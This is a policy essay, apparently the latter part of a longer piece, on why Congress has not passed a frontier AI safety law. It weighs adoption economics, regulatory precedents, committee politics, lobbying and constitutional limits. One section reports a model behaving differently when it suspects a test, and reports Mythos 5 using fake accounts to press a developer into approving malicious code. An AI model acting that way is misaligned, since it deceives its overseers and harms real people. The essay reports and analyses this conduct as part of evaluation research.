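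The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice generally reverses if regulators learn about harms from real use, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can undo it. Which model is better depends on the danger. Companies have learned a good deal from AI break-ins that did limited damage, but learning about engineered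 viruses in the same way could require an epidemic.

### How much risk to accept

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI could make everyone far richer but might kill everyone. He asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. According to Jones's (2025) summary of the findings, people should accept a 33 percent risk if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but only 2 percent or less if each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the second case, all later doublings together add only as much as the first, so even limitless wealth cannot justify much risk.

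If AI halved death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25 percent, even if each doubling of consumption added only a quarter as much to their well-being as the one before. Extra years of healthy life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. This is the best economic argument against a long pause, because it includes the harm to patients whom a pause would leave without a cure.

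But the model counts a death from AI the same as a death from cancer, even though extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A legislator who cared about those generations would accept much less risk. The model also includes only two options, developing AI or not developing it, although a government could pay to make it safer.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which U.S. policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP annually for 20 years. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

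His full model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, about 6,000 times the $50 million that Romney's bill authorized for its new office.

The weak point in Jones's paper is its assumption about how much spending on safety would reduce the risk. Jones is concerned that someone could use AI to engineer a deadly virus, or that an AI system could wipe out humanity by itself (Gilson 2026). Governments already know some ways to limit deaths from a virus, such as producing vaccines faster. Nobody knows how much research it would take to control a superintelligence, or whether the research would succeed. So although the paper makes a strong case for spending on safety, it does not show that any particular rule is worthwhile.

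### Harm that nobody can undo

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives a different reason for caution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when regulators know little about a harm that would be permanent, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. He also supports special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

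In a hypothetical example, a developer is choosing how to release a model. Publishing the weights would bring $10 billion in benefits, while offering the model only through the company's own computers would bring $8 billion. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will later discover a danger that would cost $50 billion. The developer could withdraw the hosted model in time to avoid that cost but could not recall the published weights.

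Publication has a net value of $5 billion, which is its $10 billion benefit minus an expected loss of $5 billion. The hosted release is worth at least $7.2 billion, even if withdrawing it would eliminate all its benefits. The hosted release is less profitable, but it is the better choice because it can be withdrawn. The license tiers in the Romney group's framework would have let officials impose that kind of limit on a release.

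Sunstein's principle is harder to apply when both choices do permanent harm. Deaths among patients waiting for a drug are as permanent as deaths from a virus. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change in society practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Extinction meets that definition, as does the publication of a model's weights once enough people have copied them, but a bad statute does not, because Congress can repeal it.

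### Nuclear power and social media

Lindsey Graham offered nuclear licensing as a model for AI in 2023, but nuclear power is also a well-known warning about over-regulation. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978 and burned large amounts of coal and gas instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. If that estimate is roughly right, the reactors that utilities never built would have saved many more lives.

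Regulation only partly explains why American reactors became so expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as labor supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. The case of nuclear power shows that excessive caution can kill people, and that it is hard to work out afterward how many deaths a rule caused.

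Social media is the usual example of regulating too little. Congress gave online platforms broad legal protection in 1996, and Facebook opened in 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Good evidence of this harm came 18 years after the site opened, when billions of people were already using social media and several of the world's largest companies depended on it.

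Neither precedent fits AI closely. A reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable, but it cannot copy itself or kill everyone. Social media did its damage gradually, and Congress can still regulate it. Social media is a better precedent for AI companions or lost jobs than for an engineered epidemic, because a country that waited 18 years for good evidence of that risk might not get another chance to regulate.

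### The lead over Chinese models

Opponents warn that strict rules would let China catch up. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, White House adviser David Sacks cited the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to argue that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

The lead is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a common index. On December 3, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Other estimates are somewhat longer. NDTV reports that AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated about 4.4 months in September.

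A 90-day review like the one in Romney's bill would therefore use up nearly all of the lead that Raschka measured. But the delays would not accumulate if a company kept working on its next model during each review. Every release would come 90 days later, so the lead in public models would shrink by 90 days only once. The company's internal models need not fall behind at all, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A pause in development, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would reduce the lead more because the lead would keep shrinking until the pause ended.

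The short U.S. lead over China also limits what an American rule can achieve alone. If an official blocked a dangerous ability, a downloadable Chinese model might provide it a few months later. But not everyone could run that model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 needs 64 or more AI chips. That requirement would stop a novice with a laptop but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

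A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, selected partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead because of the delay.

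Amodei also describes the drawbacks of too much caution. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their looser rules. He was defending his company and gave no figures for attacks prevented or research lost. Still, his account shows a developer accepting both delay and over-blocking when no law required either.

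Competition can make AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that each want to build a powerful AI first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about rivals' progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. The model assumes that finishing first is worth a great deal, which fits superintelligence better than ordinary products. It suggests that a rule binding every American developer could reduce the danger at home, but that a rival abroad would still pressure them all to take fewer precautions.

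### Tests that a model can recognize

Most of the proposals depend on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly examined Anthropic's evidence that its own models are safe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from AI that automates research.

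In October, METR examined the danger that a model might work against its developer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

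This finding counts against stopping the July models, since an independent reviewer thought they were probably safe. It also counts against waiting long to regulate, because limited ability protects only temporarily. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's later estimate that AI abilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

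Better access would not solve the whole problem, because models increasingly recognize tests. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model's good behavior in a test it recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

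A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its bad behavior look harmless. In July, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

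Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. A regulator would also have trouble telling which. To illustrate the effect of testing errors with invented figures, if 20 of every 1,000 models were dangerous, and a test caught 90 percent of those but wrongly failed 5 percent of the safe ones, the regulator would block 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, and let 2 dangerous models through.

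If the dangerous models learn to recognize the test and it catches only 30 percent of them, 14 of them get through, and the regulator still blocks 49 safe models. Both kinds of error are then serious. The regulator would see only that fewer models were failing the test, which would look like progress.

Developers and regulators should measure both how often they allow something dangerous and how often they block something safe. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends recording how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The company also concedes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Congress could likewise require a regulator to report the safe models it delayed as well as the dangerous ones it missed.

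### Devices for limiting both errors

Size thresholds protect small developers well, but they miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Congress could let officials move the compute threshold in either direction within fixed limits, for example no lower than 10^25 operations. The House text would already delay any increase for at least 180 days after publication, and applying the same delay to reductions would protect companies from sudden changes.

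Definitions are easier to keep current when officials can change the tests without changing the law. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. That could force verifiers to update their methods for models that can detect when they are being tested, as long as someone had developed a better method.

Expiry dates keep bad rules from lasting forever, but they also end good ones. They work well for emergency orders, because an official who wants to keep a model offline has to justify it again. They are riskier for a whole safety program, because companies that want it gone only have to block a renewal vote, while its supporters need a new majority in both chambers. Congress could reduce that advantage by requiring an independent review a year before the expiry date and guaranteeing a vote on renewal. An expiry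 date on preemption has the opposite effect, because states regain the power to regulate if Congress does nothing.

Staged duties come closest to the economists' advice. A government could allow a new model first for the developer's own tests, then for vetted customers, and then for the public, requiring more evidence at each stage. Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that this is possible. Staging limits over-regulation because a model can be useful before it has passed every test, and it leaves time to stop if something goes wrong. But the first stage has to include internal use, because a loss of control can begin there. The FRONTIER Act stages its duties mainly by the developer's revenue and spending, which are less closely related to danger than who has access to the model.

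Court review protects companies from officials who exaggerate a risk, but judges are no better able than verifiers to tell whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. One compromise would be to require stronger evidence for longer orders, because a mistaken order does more harm the longer it stays in force. A judge might approve a two-week suspension on modest evidence but demand much more before extending it to three months.

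## Why Congress has not passed a law

As of December 6, 2026, neither chamber had voted on whether to pass a bill to regulate frontier models for catastrophic risk. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, said in September that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor", Saxena reports. Most of the obstacles also delay bills unrelated to AI. But AI involves unusually many committees, and it changes faster than Congress usually legislates.

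### Eight committees for one draft

In the House, a bill goes to every committee with authority over part of it, and each can delay it. The Great American AI Act draft covered frontier models as well as matters such as classroom curricula and teacher training, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees.

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none of those bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." Splitting the draft let the research programs move ahead but left the safety rules in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

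A sponsor's choice of regulator or remedy can also change which committees have to approve the bill. A bill that relies on the Energy Department may go to a different committee from one that relies on the Department of Homeland Security, and liability bills usually go to the Judiciary committees.

Committee chairs decide which bills come up for a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026), so one reluctant chair can hold up a bill that most members support. In the House, 218 members can force a bill to the floor by signing a petition, but this requires some members of the majority to defy their leaders.

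Several senators want one committee to take the lead. Ben Ray Luján (D-New Mexico) called for a bipartisan select committee on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper (2026) made a similar proposal on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. Hickenlooper had not yet endorsed either of them, which gave both a reason to consider his proposal.

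Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on December 1 he lost to Schumer, who has not taken a public position on the idea. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

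Cruz objects to taking AI away from the existing committees, but Hickenlooper's letter describes a body that would "complement" them. That wording avoids a fight, but a select committee that could only hold hearings would leave every existing committee able to block a bill. One that could write bills would be more useful, but the chairs of the existing committees would have more reason to oppose it.

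The House has overcome that resistance before. In June 2002 it set up a temporary select committee to combine the recommendations of about a dozen committees into a bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill about five weeks later, less than a year after the September 11 attacks, when few chairs wanted to be seen defending their committees' jurisdiction.

### Four Republicans, or eleven

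Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, counting independents who side with them. The table shows how many Republican votes they would need if every member voted and every Democrat voted yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
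| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House count of 259 to 173 leaves out three seats. If Democrats won all three, they would need votes from 28 House Republicans to override a veto.

Democrats are unlikely to vote as a bloc. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a split between members who want to challenge tech billionaires and members who prefer an approach friendlier to innovation. For each Democratic senator who votes no, a bill's supporters need one more Republican to end debate. If six Democrats opposed it, they would need ten Republicans.

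Four Republican senators might support a bill. Hawley has already sponsored a testing bill and a liability bill, and Cruz says he wants common ground on catastrophic risk. Finding 11 to override a veto would be much harder, because they would be voting against a president of their own party who calls the danger a hoax. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defense authorization. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto whatever they passed.

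A safety law therefore probably needs either Trump's signature or inclusion in a bill that Congress would pass over his objection. Some Republicans do vote for AI-related measures he accepts. The energy and data center law won 73 votes to advance in the Senate, six more than needed to override a veto.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework. He doubted they could do this and still convince voters that the law addressed all their concerns. Full alignment would also rule out proposals for a new AI regulator.

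### The calendar

The American Action Forum has counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Any that have not become law by January 3 will expire, as Romney's bill did two years earlier.

All bills expire at the end of a two-year Congress, but few subjects change as much as AI does in that time. AP notes that two years ago, people knew AI best for looking things up and generating images. Frontier models now solve complex problems on their own and write internal code for the companies that make them. A sponsor who wrote a bill for the models of January 2025 would have had to revise it several times to keep up.

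A law would also take time to implement. If the new Congress spent all of 2027 passing the FRONTIER Act, the first safety frameworks might not appear until the end of 2028, and licensed verifiers would start work even later. Some advocates would rather slow AI development than try to make Congress act faster. Irreplaceable, a group that began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, argues that a pause would give legislators time to write a good law.

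Elections also leave Congress less time to pass a law. When a reporter asked Cantwell in early June whether Congress could pass something that year, she replied, "It's June," according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms, when they might have more control over the result. Some Republican critics of the industry, such as Hawley, did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win.

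In September, after the industry's warnings, Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Speaker Johnson said Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its edge over China, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, but he had already signaled that the House would not act first.

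The Democrats who waited got what they wanted when their party won both chambers. But the same reasoning could delay a law again, because Democrats hoping to win the White House in 2028 may prefer to write one without having to satisfy Trump. Hickenlooper is arguing against more delay, calling the next Congress a "two-year audition".

### What the November–December session did

Congress did work on AI after the election. It passed the energy and data center law and moved the three China chip bills toward the defense authorization. On December 3, Tim Scott (R-South Carolina), chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the chip bills needed, Eastland reports.

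One of the three bills would keep companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. The third would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, but negotiators softened it so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

The defense bill had not passed by December 6, but the frontier safety bills had not come even that far.

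The energy law deals with electricity costs, which voters see on their bills, and the chip measures are meant to restrain China, a goal that members of both parties support. The chip measures were also attached to a must-pass bill. A law on loss of control has a harder time attracting the same coalition because it would impose duties on leading American companies to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

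### Preemption as the price of a law

A federal safety law appeals to much of the industry mainly because it could replace state laws. Kat Cammack (R-Florida) said in March that companies could not "really survive" with 50 different frameworks. Many Democrats would lose the only binding safety rules that exist if they gave up state laws for a federal law that turned out to be weak.

Neither party is united on whether to bar states from regulating AI. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, credits Texas, Florida and Utah with holding AI companies accountable while Congress failed to act. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 showed how little Republican support there was for a moratorium on its own. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said that December that he would support a moratorium if states could still regulate issues such as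 harm to children, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

The two sides can fail to make a deal even when both would gain from one. Suppose a company spends $30 million a year complying with state laws and would spend $20 million complying with one federal law stricter than any of them. The company would save $10 million, and the public would be safer. But the company could not count on that saving if states could still add their own rules. If the federal law barred states from adding rules, the public would depend on Congress to keep the law up to date, and Congress's record on AI gives people little reason to trust it to do that.

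The June draft would also have overridden more state law than a deal on AI safety required. Trahan's office said it would displace parts of a California law on labeling AI-generated content and another law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Neither law has much to do with catastrophic risk. Leaving them alone would have given the draft's opponents less to object to, but companies would also have gained less from the draft.

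OpenAI has narrowed the disagreement somewhat. In June it asked Congress to build on existing state measures, including the Illinois law, an approach Semafor calls "reverse federalism". If the federal rules matched the strongest state law, the remaining dispute would be whether states could go further later.

Some advocates want Democrats to rule out overriding stronger state laws before they negotiate. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, after the election, more than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose committee leaders who would refuse to override those laws. Refusing would protect the state laws, but it would also take away the committee leaders' best offer to Republicans, whose votes Democrats will need in the Senate.

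Disputes over preemption have blocked other technology bills. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because California Democrats feared it would weaken their state's privacy law.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO, a watchdog group. That was 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

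The filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to only $5.79 million for the quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference from its $7.5 million total to accounting methods, since Nvidia used a definition from the tax code and the other two used the one in the lobbying law. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

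Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company was promoting its own safety bill as well as trying to shape other people's bills, so lobbying totals alone don't show what a company asked for.

Nvidia's experience suggests that the effect of lobbying depends on the political climate. Senator Jim Banks (R-Indiana) says the company spent $5 million to defeat his chip bill in 2025. Nvidia had already spent $6.04 million on lobbying by the end of September 2026, but after the scandal over Huang, congressional leaders agreed to put a successor to the bill in the defense authorization.

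Much more money went into the elections through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic and Amodei.

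| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, by the first count | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway.

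The biggest contest between the networks was a New York primary involving Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from election records that they spent $21.3 million on that race, about two-fifths of their spending in all the primaries. Bores lost, although the side supporting him spent more. The fight also led Brockman to cancel a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

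The networks then pulled back, and Sledge found that just before the general election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Candidates also did not always take the positions their supporters wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

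Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's budget shows that this is wrong about the two networks, but it is closer to the truth for the industry's largest individual donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Donors that large have interests besides AI safety, so not all of that money counts as opposition to a safety law.

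Democrats also took industry money. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* describes a review that found that AI-linked donors gave unusually large support to the five leaders of the House Democratic commission on AI. But those donors had differing goals. Among the five leaders, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was a top beneficiary of Public First, and Ted Lieu wrote the Kill Switch Act and has fought preemption.

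Spending money probably works better for blocking a law than for passing one, because a bill's supporters have to win at every stage, while a company that wants to stop it needs only one committee chair, 41 senators or the president. Any industry has this advantage, but the AI industry is unusual because one of its leading companies finances the campaign for stricter rules.

### Who explains AI to Congress

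Congress once had its own experts on new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, produced about 750 studies for members of both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off its funding to save about $22 million a year. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of the work with a science and technology team it expanded in 2019.

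Without an office like that, members rely more on company executives, advocacy groups and temporary panels. In 2023 Schumer organized nine forums on AI that were closed to the press and the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that this secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, because few people outside understood the proposals or why they mattered. Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Open forums would have left a more useful record, but the Judiciary Committee's public hearings that year did not lead to a law either.

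The House set up a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members in February 2024, led by Obernolte and Lieu, according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. Johnson declined to revive it in the next Congress, which left members of the two parties with one less place to learn about AI together. Democrats responded in December 2025 by forming their own commission to develop expertise with "the innovation community" and others, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office.

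The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November 2026, partly fills that gap. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia lead it with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsored the Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen members have joined. The caucus plans to help write bills, investigate why AI systems malfunction, and advise Congress on how to respond when they do.

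A caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas. This one plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Those contacts could give Congress an explanation within hours of an accident, but a company asked about its own failure has reasons to leave things out. For AI, this is a worse problem than a general shortage of expertise, because developers hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models.

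### What the courts require

Courts affect how Congress has to write a safety law. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overturned that precedent in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means.

*Loper Bright* arose because a federal agency required herring boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their fishing, although the statute did not clearly allow this. A similar dispute could arise over AI audits. If Congress wants developers to pay for their own verifiers, it should say so in the law.

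Another rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 to limit the EPA's power to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. An official who halted all frontier training under a general duty of "reasonable care" would probably lose in court for the same reason. The Sanders–Casar bill would be safer from this objection because Congress itself would order the pause.

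These decisions encourage sponsors to put details into the statute, but details about AI quickly become outdated. A law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations leaves little room for argument in court, but it may miss dangerous models within a few years. Covering "models with dangerous capabilities" instead would make the law last longer but invite years of litigation.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still write a statute that gives an agency discretion, including by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges would then mainly check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Congress could therefore let an official lower a compute threshold within fixed limits. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose to forbid this, though the ruling did not require them to.

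The First Amendment is another obstacle, because most of the milder bills would require companies to publish something. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Courts more readily allow the government to require plain facts about a product. A developer would therefore have trouble challenging a requirement to report a stolen model, but it would have a better case against having to publish its opinion of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe.

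The Supreme Court has not decided whether limits on publishing AI model weights violate the First Amendment. An appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting weights is weaker, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code.

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, because a hotel could be penalized before it had a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker. S. 2938 has a similar weakness because it provides no way to appeal a request for code or weights. Congress could fix this by letting developers challenge a request before fines begin.

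Constitutional limits explain some of the wording of these bills better than they explain why none has passed. Congress has never enacted a frontier AI safety law, so no court has had the chance to strike one down.

### Public opinion and the case for going slowly

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. An exit poll in November found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

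But the exit poll combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity prices and water use. Voters who want action on their power bills have already received some. Public opinion can persuade members to pass something, but it gives them little help in choosing among licenses, audits and a ban, or between the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill.

People have also long argued that passing laws should be hard. James Madison warned in the Federalist Papers about "the facility and excess of law-making". Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto there by arguing that stopping more bad laws justified blocking a few good ones. The loose definitions in some early AI proposals, including S. 2938 and the first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, support their view. The 2025 moratorium failed partly because the Senate had time to reconsider it.

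Delay improves a bill only if someone uses the time to revise it, as Obernolte and Trahan did with their June draft. S. 2938 has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, but its definition of loss of control has not changed.

Hamilton's argument also assumes that Congress can pass a good law later and that the harm in the meantime will be tolerable. Both are often true of taxes or highways, but with AI, officials have not waited for Congress. The Commerce Department used export law to suspend two Anthropic models.
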